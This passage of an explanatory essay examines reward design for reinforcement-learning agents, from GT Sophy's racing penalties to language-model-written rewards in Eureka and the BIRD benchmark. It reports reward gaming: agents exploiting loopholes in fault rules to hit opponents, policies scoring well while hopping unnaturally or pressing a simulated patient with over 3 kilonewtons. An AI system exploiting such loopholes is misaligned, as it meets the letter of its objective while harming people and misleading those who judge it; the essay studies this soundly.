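A prime marks the value after the time step. Here $l$ is the distance along the center line, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t_{\text{off}}$ and $t_{\text{wall}}$ are the total times spent off the track and against a wall. For each tire, $s_k$ measures how much it slips and $\theta_k$ is the angle of the slip. Opponent $i$ is ahead by a distance $d_i$, and the bold letters are the velocities of the two cars.

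The aim of a race is to finish first, so the progress term, which rewards distance covered, reflects the designers' belief about what helps an agent learn. The term seems to have been necessary. The *Peer Review File* for the study quotes an early draft in which an agent given a fixed penalty for every time step instead never learned to complete the track.

Rewarding progress alone did not teach the agent to race, because it would follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added the reward for gaining ground on cars up to 20 meters behind or 40 meters ahead. An agent that falls back loses the reward it gained, so it can't build up reward by repeatedly passing the same car, the way the boat in CoastRunners did by repeatedly hitting the same targets. In races between teams of four, leaving this term out cut the agent's score from about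 20 points out of 39 to about 15.

The passing reward also seems to have caused a flaw in GT Sophy's tactics. The agent tended to pass at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it back. One referee pointed out that experienced drivers often follow a rival for a while, because fighting for position slows both cars. The referee attributed GT Sophy's early passing to the short period over which the reward judged a pass. The agent's discount factor also favored early rewards, since a reward 30 seconds away counted for only about 4 percent of an immediate one.

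The penalty for leaving the track enforces a rule against cutting corners, and it evidently also helped the agent learn to drive. Without it, the agent was slower in solo laps on one track, even with no penalty for cutting corners, averaging 115.07 seconds instead of 114.47. The share of laps within the track limits also fell from 98 to 90 percent.

### Turning fault into a penalty

Contact between cars is common in racing, and stewards punish only some of it. They consider who caused the contact and what happened to the cars afterward. GT Sophy received data from the game on whether it had touched another car, but not on who was at fault.

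Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to discourage collisions. The team first penalized every collision. The agent became timid, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached, because the penalty also applied to collisions that others caused. With a very large penalty, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove on alone.

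The team next tried to penalize only collisions that were the agent's fault. They wanted to train a program to assign blame but had too few labeled examples, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every set of rules had a loophole that let the agent hit an opponent without being penalized. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the agents much too aggressive.

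This is probably because any rule about fault leaves some contact unpenalized. A steward can still punish a driver who exploits the wording of the rule, but a formula penalizes only what it specifies.

GT Sophy drove against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, just over a week before its first public races in July 2021. It pushed cars out of the way and blocked them aggressively, and the feedback was that it would be thrown out of a real event. The team then settled on the combination in the table. A small penalty for any collision closed the loopholes, and larger penalties covered the clearest offenses. The unsporting-collision penalty applied only on the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe. It covered rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and collisions in a bend unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind.

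Removing parts of these penalties made the agent more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers found its driving far too unsporting. By the removal test, the designers' judgment about conduct affected how the agent drove.

But the same penalties produced different behavior depending on which opponents the agent trained against. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when it later raced better opponents. An agent that trained against aggressive cars learned to keep away from all other cars and raced poorly. The team got the balance it wanted by choosing well-behaved training opponents by hand.

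After training, a committee studied scores, plots and videos of many saved policies and picked those that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers' opinions also influenced the final choice. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many versions of the reward until the test drivers accepted the agent's behavior, while trying to keep the agent from giving up too many positions. The agent used the resulting policy for the first 2,100 meters and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

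One referee objected that human expertise had gone into almost everything, from the reward to the choice of the final policy, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

### The races of July and October 2021

Four copies of GT Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. The humans won 86 points to 70 in July, but GT Sophy won the rematch 104 to 52 in October.

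Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces GT Sophy's July defeat to three weaknesses. One car spun off when it switched mid-corner between a policy for driving alone and one for traffic. Others drove too slowly when a rival was far ahead. When Tomoaki Yamanaka tried to retake second place on the last lap, GT Sophy braked and let him through, because its training opponents had never been good enough to attempt such a pass.

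The team's remedies were mostly changes to things other than the reward. They trained one larger network for all situations, added practice at chasing distant cars and found better opponents to train against. They also made small changes to the reward.

GT Sophy's conduct changed much less than its results. In July, the agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty. At Sarthe in October, the agents again received two collision penalties, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to compare the two sides, but nothing in them suggests that GT Sophy won the rematch by driving more roughly.

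### Staying between the lines

Sony later adapted GT Sophy for Gran Turismo 7. Wurman told Digital Trends that Polyphony wanted the agent to be a very good example of racing style. The earlier agent sometimes put two tires on the grass, which was legal in the game, but a driver couldn't do it in a real race car. The team changed the training to keep the agent between the lines, and it became "a little cleaner" while remaining very fast.

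The reward for the 2022 Gran Turismo agent penalized it when at least three of its tires were out of bounds, the game's definition of off the track. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists a newer version that penalizes the time any single tire spends off the track. This is stricter than the game's limit, so the designers must have wanted more than legal driving.

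The newer reward also penalizes large changes in the steering angle and frequent changes of direction. These penalties may help the agent keep control or make it look more like a human driver, but they can't protect a machine, because a car in a game has no steering gear to wear out. Ma and colleagues say only that the first penalty discourages large, sudden changes.

### Measuring sportsmanship with two clocks

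Ma and colleagues had a language model write rewards for the same game. They gave it only a one-sentence goal, to win races while obeying the usual rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. They then needed a way to check rule-following and sportsmanship without stewards.

In races against 19 built-in drivers, they measured how long an agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. To set a limit for each time, they trained GT Sophy five times and took the highest value. The procedure came from tests of a vision-based racing agent earlier in 2025. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last, whatever its actual place.

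In the ten runs of the full method, a person watched the best agent of each round and commented on its driving. All ten runs produced an agent within the limits, and three of those agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten runs produced an agent within the limits, even though the goal asked for good sportsmanship.

Ma and colleagues call the two times a proxy and note that human experts normally judge agents meant for release. Collision time leaves out most of what a steward considers:

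- It ignores fault, so a car that someone else hits is charged as much as the car that hit it.
- It ignores harm. A tap that sends a rival into a wall may last a tenth of a second, while two cars that rub doors for three seconds add thirty times as much.
- It misses aggressive blocking that involves no contact, although blocking was one of the complaints about GT Sophy before its first races.

The limits also make sense only if GT Sophy's own conduct is acceptable. An agent passes if it spends no more time in contact than the worst of five GT Sophys, and it gains nothing by driving more cleanly. Later agents are therefore judged partly by what Wurman's team, the stewards and the test drivers considered fair racing in 2021, reduced to two numbers.

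Designers of a more faithful measure would still have to account for disagreement between people. When ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents by the same one-sentence goal, they agreed with each other 79 percent of the time.

### Which terms would fade with more training?

Most of OpenAI Five's reward terms reflect their designers' beliefs about how to win. A designer who learned that gold doesn't help a team win would have no reason to reward it. But a designer might keep the collision penalties in Gran Turismo even after learning that they make the agent finish in a lower position.

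With enough training, a Dota agent probably would not need the rewards for gold, experience and towers. The agents trained only on wins became fairly strong, and agents learned creep blocking without a specific reward for it. The passing reward in Gran Turismo might likewise become unnecessary if the agent could plan over a whole race.

But a term keeps affecting the agent after it is no longer needed. Berner and colleagues modeled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a hero earns reward for gaining gold but loses none when it spends the gold. An agent that maximizes such a reward may not play the best Dota. The team found a hint of this by accident, when setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero produced an agent that beat the original in about 55 percent of games while earning roughly the same reward. They believe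 training had missed the improvement because it barely changed the reward. More training on the same formula would not necessarily fix this, so the designers would have to phase out the extra terms.

The collision penalties would remain necessary, because a better driver can still gain from hitting someone. If training included stewards' time penalties, an agent that cared only about winning would learn to avoid only the contact that loses time on average. Suppose a shove gains three seconds and stewards punish it 40 percent of the time with a loss of five seconds. The expected loss is two seconds, so the agent would shove. Someone who thinks shoving is wrong even when it gains time needs a separate reward term or a much harsher steward.

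Penalties for bad conduct can make an agent timid, but this effect can fade as the agent improves. Early versions of GT Sophy became timid when the team penalized every collision. Later versions also had such a penalty, but Sony AI reports that they no longer shied away from opponents, because they had learned to drive safely at close quarters and had practiced against better partners.

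## Choosing the weights: people and language models

GT Sophy's designers knew from the start that collisions were bad, but had difficulty deciding how heavily to penalize each one. Designers usually choose such weights by trying some numbers, watching the agent and adjusting them. Since 2023, language models have taken over part of this work.

### A weight as a rate of exchange

A weight determines how much of one thing the agent should give up to get more of another. Suppose a walking robot has the reward

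$$r=e^{-\epsilon}-w\,c$$

where $\epsilon$ is its error in following the commanded speed, $c$ is the change in its motor commands and $w$ is the weight on that change. Gait A follows the command closely but jerkily, with an error of 0.1 and an action change of 5. Gait B is smooth but less accurate, with an error of 0.3 and an action change of 1.

| Weight on action change | Reward for gait A | Reward for gait B | Better gait |
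|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.731 | A |
| 0.041 | 0.700 | 0.700 | About equal |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.641 | B |

The preferred gait changes where the two rewards are equal:

$$w=\frac{e^{-0.1}-e^{-0.3}}{5-1}\approx 0.041$$

Weights of 0.01 and 0.04 both favor gait A, so two designers could disagree by a factor of four and get the same gait. Raising the weight from 0.04 to 0.042 changes the gait, although hardly anyone comparing two tables of weights would notice the difference. A real robot has many more possible gaits, so its behavior may change gradually over some ranges of a weight and suddenly in others.

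The rate of exchange also depends on how large the robot's error already is. At a weight of 0.041 and an error of 0.1, reducing the action change by one unit makes up for about 0.05 of extra error. At an error of 2, it makes up for about 0.36, because the exponential is nearly flat there. A single weight therefore sets a range of exchange rates, and the designer who chooses it is probably thinking only of good gaits.

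### What driving rewards imply about crashes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out the exchange rates hidden in published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared staying parked with a gamble in which the car arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. If $G$ is the total reward for each outcome, the reward function is indifferent between the two when

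$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose the car gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Then $p$ is 5/6, or five completed trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometers long, this reward favors driving as long as the car covers more than 55 kilometers per crash. A designer who wanted a million kilometers per crash would have to set the penalty at about a million points.

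The team could apply the test to nine published rewards. Seven of them ranked a trip that ends in a crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car would have been acceptable at 2,000 times the team's rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

The researchers who wrote these rewards surely consider a crash worse than their penalties suggest. They may have kept the penalties low because a heavy penalty can stop an agent from learning, since an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. A low penalty may then reflect a belief about learning, like the thirst penalty for the grid animal. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Readers can't assume that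 the weight in a finished reward matches how its designer would really trade progress for crashes.

Weights are hard to choose partly because the terms have different units, and there is no agreed way to convert legal penalties or a passenger's fear into kilometers. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. Governments already do this for some risks, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. But designers would still have to choose what to measure. A term that rewards each kilometer of progress gives the same average reward to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

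### Training, watching and revising

Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed their driving rewards. All eight that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the weights or terms and trained again until they were satisfied.

Unrecorded judgments can enter a reward this way. Suppose a designer watches a trained robot and thinks its walk looks tired. She may not have known that she disliked such a walk until she saw one. She raises the weight on foot height from 0.3 to 0.5, likes the next version better and stops there. Her paper lists the 0.5, perhaps as the weight on a foot-clearance term, but doesn't mention the tired walk or the four other weights she tried.

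The weights also depend on which faults happened to appear. If no version of the robot swung its arms wildly, the designer had no reason to penalize that, and someone who later uses the same weights with a different training algorithm may get a robot that swings its arms wildly. Inverse reward design tries to allow for such gaps.

Knox and colleagues object to trial and error in principle because it changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept it when the designer is tuning a shaping reward that she keeps separate from the true reward, or when watching the agent changes her mind about what the task requires, as happened with the tired-looking robot. Few published rewards separate these cases, so a reader can't tell whether the designer changed a weight because she had learned something about what she wanted or because the change helped the algorithm learn.

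Researchers who study this process also have trouble measuring its results. In a study by He and Dragan, 14 robotics experts designed rewards, over four rounds of revision, for the driving behavior they personally preferred. Nobody knew the experts' true preferences, so the researchers counted seven kinds of obvious failure, such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. This count can show that a reward is bad, but not whether it matches one expert's taste better than another's.

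### Thirty experts and the hungry animal

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by using a task with a known goal. In this task, which Singh, Lewis and Barto had studied earlier, a simulated animal moves around a grid. It should spend as many time steps as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty. A reward function for the animal consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

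The 30 participants had experience or training in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They received $40, and the ten whose agents did best would get another $10. After seeing the first 12 participants struggle, the team reduced the grid from 36 squares to 16 for the rest.

Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each time step without hunger, but 97 percent of participants added shaping. For 53 percent, the final reward did not encode the task, because its best policy did worse than the best policy under the plain reward in at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighboring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

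The main cause seems to have been that participants scored each state by how good it was to be in, which 83 percent did at some point. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. With these scores, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks reasonable. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps away and the animal eats for ten steps, the average time before it gets thirsty. It earns 2.7 on the way there, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, or about 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

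The participants knew exactly what they wanted, so these failures came from translating their preferences into a reward. A reward may therefore fail to match its designer's preference even when the designer is an expert and the formula has only four numbers.

Booth and colleagues also asked whether designers fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easier arrangements, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant gave up a reward that had produced about 138,000 time steps without hunger for one that produced about 1,000. This definition of overfitting is rather broad, since the team counted a loss with any of the three algorithms, regardless of which one the participant had chosen.

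A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Correlations between rankings from different algorithms, over a smaller set of rewards, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

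In this small world, a good set of weights worked well mostly with the learner it was tested with. Teams that copy weights from the standard quadruped table usually copy its training algorithm too, which probably reduces the problem. Still, part of what looks like a designer's taste in a table of weights may be an adjustment to the algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn.

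### Checking a reward against comparisons

Another way to help designers is to record which behavior somebody prefers and check the weights against that record. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did over an episode. A person says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. The score is

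$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and $Y_0$ pairs that only the person does. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement.

The driving rewards of 10, 0 and −50 used above are the team's example. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 points on average, more than the 0 for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function ranks that pair incorrectly and the other five pairs among the four options correctly, so its score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the score, and potential-based shaping doesn't either, provided the trajectories start in the same way and the task never ends.

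The team tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between two ready-made rewards for the hungry animal. When they saw only the formulas, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time. With the score they did so 93 percent of the time, and with the score and a plot of the rankings, 95 percent. The practitioners believed that a domain expert had ranked the trajectories, but the ranking came from the task's own measure of success. The experiment therefore shows that the score helps people find a reward that serves a known goal, but it didn't test whether the score captures a person's own preferences.

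In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. This time a person, one of the paper's authors, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All 11 could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score.

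Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The groups were small and the standard errors were nearly 20 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. The work was also tedious, as participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. The team later trained reward models directly on such comparisons, and in Gran Turismo 7 these models produced recognizably different driving styles.

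The participants in this study did not train any agents while choosing weights. They compared numbers with existing clips, so the judgment behind the weights was recorded as a list of preferred clips. Someone who disagreed with the result could find the comparison to dispute, which isn't possible when a designer tunes weights by watching her own robot.

### One environment at a time

Designers also struggle because one set of weights has to work everywhere. A change that fixes the robot's behavior in one room may spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and had a program combine them:

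$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ are the weights a person wrote for environment $\tilde M_i$, and $w$ are the weights that would capture the goal in all $N$ environments. Each factor comes from inverse reward design's model of the designer, so a candidate $w$ is more likely if it gives a high reward to what the robot does in each environment under the weights written for that environment.

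Two experiments compared designing a reward for one environment at a time with designing it for all the environments together. In one, 60 people used four sliders to set how far a robot arm should keep from a person's head, a person's torso, a vase and a table. In the other, 30 people set weights for crossing different kinds of terrain on a grid. Across the two, working on one environment at a time took 51 percent less time. The rewards designed this way also lost 70 percent less of the achievable true reward in new environments.

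In further tests, environments where many different weights produce the right path were quick to design for, but the weights written for them carried over less well to other environments. When almost any weights work, the designer's choice gives little information about what she wants. The advantage was largest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

The participants were crowd workers. The team showed them the path the robot should take, so the workers were turning somebody else's goal into numbers, as Booth and colleagues' experts were. Both studies show that people are bad at this and that tools can help. They provide little evidence about how much two designers would disagree if each could choose the path.

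### Eureka

If people mostly struggle with translation, a program that is good at writing code might do it better. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward function. Their system works in a loop:

1. The model receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as computer programs.
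3. The system trains a policy under each program that runs and measures it with a task score that people wrote, such as whether the hand turned the cup.
4. The best reward function goes back to the model, along with a table showing how each of its terms and the task score changed during training.
5. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the loop repeats.

For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds each and compared up to 400 reward functions. When the team gave the model only the task score, without the table of terms, results on one group of tasks fell by 29 percent.

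The team compared the winning rewards with those the benchmarks' designers had written for 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that Eureka's rewards were better on 83 percent of the tasks, but that figure (24 of 29) includes ties, so "as good or better" would be more accurate. The training settings favored the human rewards, because engineers had tuned the settings for them. But Eureka also had an advantage, because its search used the same task score that decided the comparison.

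Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that performed much better than the human rewards correlated negatively with them. The correlation tended to be weaker on harder tasks. On several tasks for two robot hands, the rewards Eureka found when it started its search from the human reward outperformed both the human reward and the rewards it found alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

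One of the paper's examples shows how little a term's name may tell a reader. The reward is for turning an object in a hand, and it subtracts 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". For an object spinning at a speed $\omega$ above 0.5, the penalty as printed is

$$e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$$

The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold and only 0.08 at twice that speed. The hand is therefore penalized less when the object spins fast than when it spins slowly, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. If a person had written this, it would probably be a mistake. Eureka's search keeps a term like this as long as the policy gets a good task score.

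### Whose judgment a generated reward holds

Under the encoding test, a term holds a person's judgment if someone with different wishes would have ended up with a different term. No one on the Eureka team preferred 0.2 over 0.3 as the weight on spinning. The team's judgment entered through the system's inputs, which were the task score, the description and the simulator's code, because a person with different wishes could have changed the reward only by changing those.

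When a language model writes a reward function, some of the human judgment in it may come from the people who wrote the code the model was trained on. That code includes many reward functions, and the model's first attempts tend to have familiar parts, such as a bonus for fingertips close to the object. The model may have inferred that this bonus helps, or it may be repeating what robotics engineers usually write. In the second case, the new reward inherits the engineers' habits, much as it would if a team copied the standard quadruped table.

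Later systems change how the search works or who judges the results. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward function tried so far in a tree, and have separate steps for changing a reward's structure and for changing only its weights. To decide where to search next, they combine past task scores with the language model's own estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes several others:

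| System | Who or what judges the candidates |
|---|---|
| Eureka, RF-Agent | A task score |
| DrEureka | A task score, after a request for stable, smooth motion; then tests on a real robot |
| REvolve | People who choose between pairs of videos and add comments |
| Text2Reward | A person who comments on videos |
| RDA | A model that looks at images and rates each stage of the task |

In REvolve and Text2Reward, people react to the agent's behavior, as designers do when they tune weights by hand, but their reactions are recorded. RDA replaces those people with a model. In the Gran Turismo searches, replacing people with a model made a well-behaved agent much less likely.

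### Comparing the methods

In the 2026 paper, researchers at Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of Edinburgh introduce BIRD, a benchmark that runs different reward-writing systems under the same conditions. They compared six systems: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, RDA, R\* and CARD. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six. Each search trained 40 policies, except with CARD, which trained four. All 21 tasks were in simulation. In ten, a robot arm handles objects on a table, in five a simple body moves or balances, in four a robot cares for a patient, and in two a humanoid walks or crawls.

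REvolve did best on every group of tasks except the humanoid ones, where RDA beat it. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another. This version of REvolve used the benchmark's measures of success instead of people's preferences, so its lead is not evidence that human judgment helps.

The team then tested 30 design choices from these systems and from their own ideas, by switching each one on and measuring the effect over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

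- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation

Most of the others, including many of the team's own, made little or no reliable difference. The team added five simple choices to RDA to produce two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

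They also measured the distance between the generated rewards and the hand-written ones included in the benchmarks. This distance ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 for rewards that lead to the same best policies. On the table-top tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for a fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The language model's first attempts were fairly close to what people had written, perhaps because the task allows few sensible rewards, or because the model had seen the benchmarks' public code. Further rounds of revision improved the policies but did not bring the rewards closer to the hand-written ones, and closeness did not predict a better score.

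These results are somewhat inconsistent with the weak correlations that Ma and colleagues found, but the two studies used different tasks, measures and language models. Both studies show that a search can do well without arriving at the human formula.

### High scores and strange behavior

Two people, both authors of the paper, rated 257 video clips of the trained policies to see whether a high score meant good behavior. They rated completion (whether the agent had done the task) and naturalness (whether it had done the task in the way they expected). They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

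The two raters agreed more on completion (rank correlation 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54), though both rated only 24 and 17 of the same clips, respectively. Each rater also saw some clips twice without warning, and their second ratings matched their first less closely on naturalness (0.71) than on completion (0.91). Some of the disagreement about naturalness therefore probably comes from each rater's own uncertainty rather than a difference in taste.

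The table shows how closely the ratings followed the benchmark's score.

| Tasks | Clips | Completion and score | Naturalness and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at a table | 79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Simple bodies | 41 | 0.57 | Not rated |
| Care for a patient | 70 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.26 | Too uniform to calculate |

For the robot arm, the policies that did the task were largely the ones that looked natural. But nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed their limbs as they walked or crawled. The raters hardly disagreed about the humanoids, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

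The fault lies in the reward, which rewards posture, speed and low effort but has no term for alternating the feet. The team ruled out the training, which often finds odd solutions, by writing two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the trained policies did. The humanoid Digit had the same problem and hopped until its designers rewarded single-foot contact.

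A policy for scratching a patient's itch was more worrying. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That would cause severe pain at the least. The designers had thought of this danger, since the reward has terms for contact force, but the other terms evidently outweighed those. The fault was in the weights, not a missing preference. The policy scored poorly on a second reward in the same benchmark, which represents the patient's preferences.

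Videos did not reliably show how well a policy performed. They don't show forces, and the human raters gave the patient-care policies higher marks for completion than the benchmark did. Claude Opus 5, the automatic judge, was about as accurate as the raters on poor policies but much less accurate on good ones. Some camera angles also hid the relevant part of the scene, and the model rated those clips anyway until a person noticed the problem.

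Two raters from the research team can't represent people in general, as the paper acknowledges. But few people would call the backward hop a walk, and the force on the arm is a measurement that doesn't depend on the raters. Across all the tasks, strange behavior was the exception among successful policies. Of the 75 clips rated high for completion, 11 were rated very low for naturalness.

### Learning aids or lost preferences?

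One could conclude from Eureka's results that most hand-written terms were only aids to learning. If a program can replace them with quite different ones and get better policies, the originals can't have mattered much in themselves. Booth and colleagues' experiments also support this conclusion, since their experts added shaping that no algorithm needed, and the best weights changed with the training settings. On this reading, a person should write down the goal and leave the rest to a search.

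Some of those terms may instead have expressed preferences, which are lost when a search optimizes only the score. Comparing rewards by task score can't reveal this loss. If an engineer gives up a little speed for a steadier walk, and the score measures only speed, her reward will score lower than one that ignores steadiness.

Ma and colleagues have some evidence for this. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and wrote comments, which the language model used to revise the reward. The humanoid trained with the revised reward scored lower and ran a little slower than the one from the ordinary search, but its gait was safer and more stable. When 20 people unfamiliar with the project compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the slower one.

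BIRD's humanoids only partly support the second reading. Their policies moved strangely, but so did the scripted policies that did well on the benchmark's hand-written reward. The people who wrote that reward presumably wanted an ordinary walk but never put that preference into the formula, so the search couldn't have removed it. The humanoids do show that a search doesn't supply preferences missing from its score. The team expects the gap between scores and natural behavior to widen as these systems get better, unless naturalness becomes part of the goal or the feedback.

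Both readings seem right, but about different terms. A bonus for moving the fingers toward an object helps the hand learn, and nothing is lost if a program finds a better one. A limit on how hard a robot may press on a person's arm is worth keeping even if it lowers every score. The formula often doesn't show which kind a term is, and designers who tune by trial and error make the two harder to distinguish, because they adjust the same weight both to help the agent learn and to enforce such limits.

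Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training one set of policies on hand-written rewards and another on generated ones, for the same robots, and asking people outside the project to judge the behavior without knowing which was which. Neither Eureka's viewers nor BIRD's raters made that comparison. If people preferred the behavior from the hand-written rewards even though those policies scored lower, the terms that the search had dropped would be the first place to look for human preferences.
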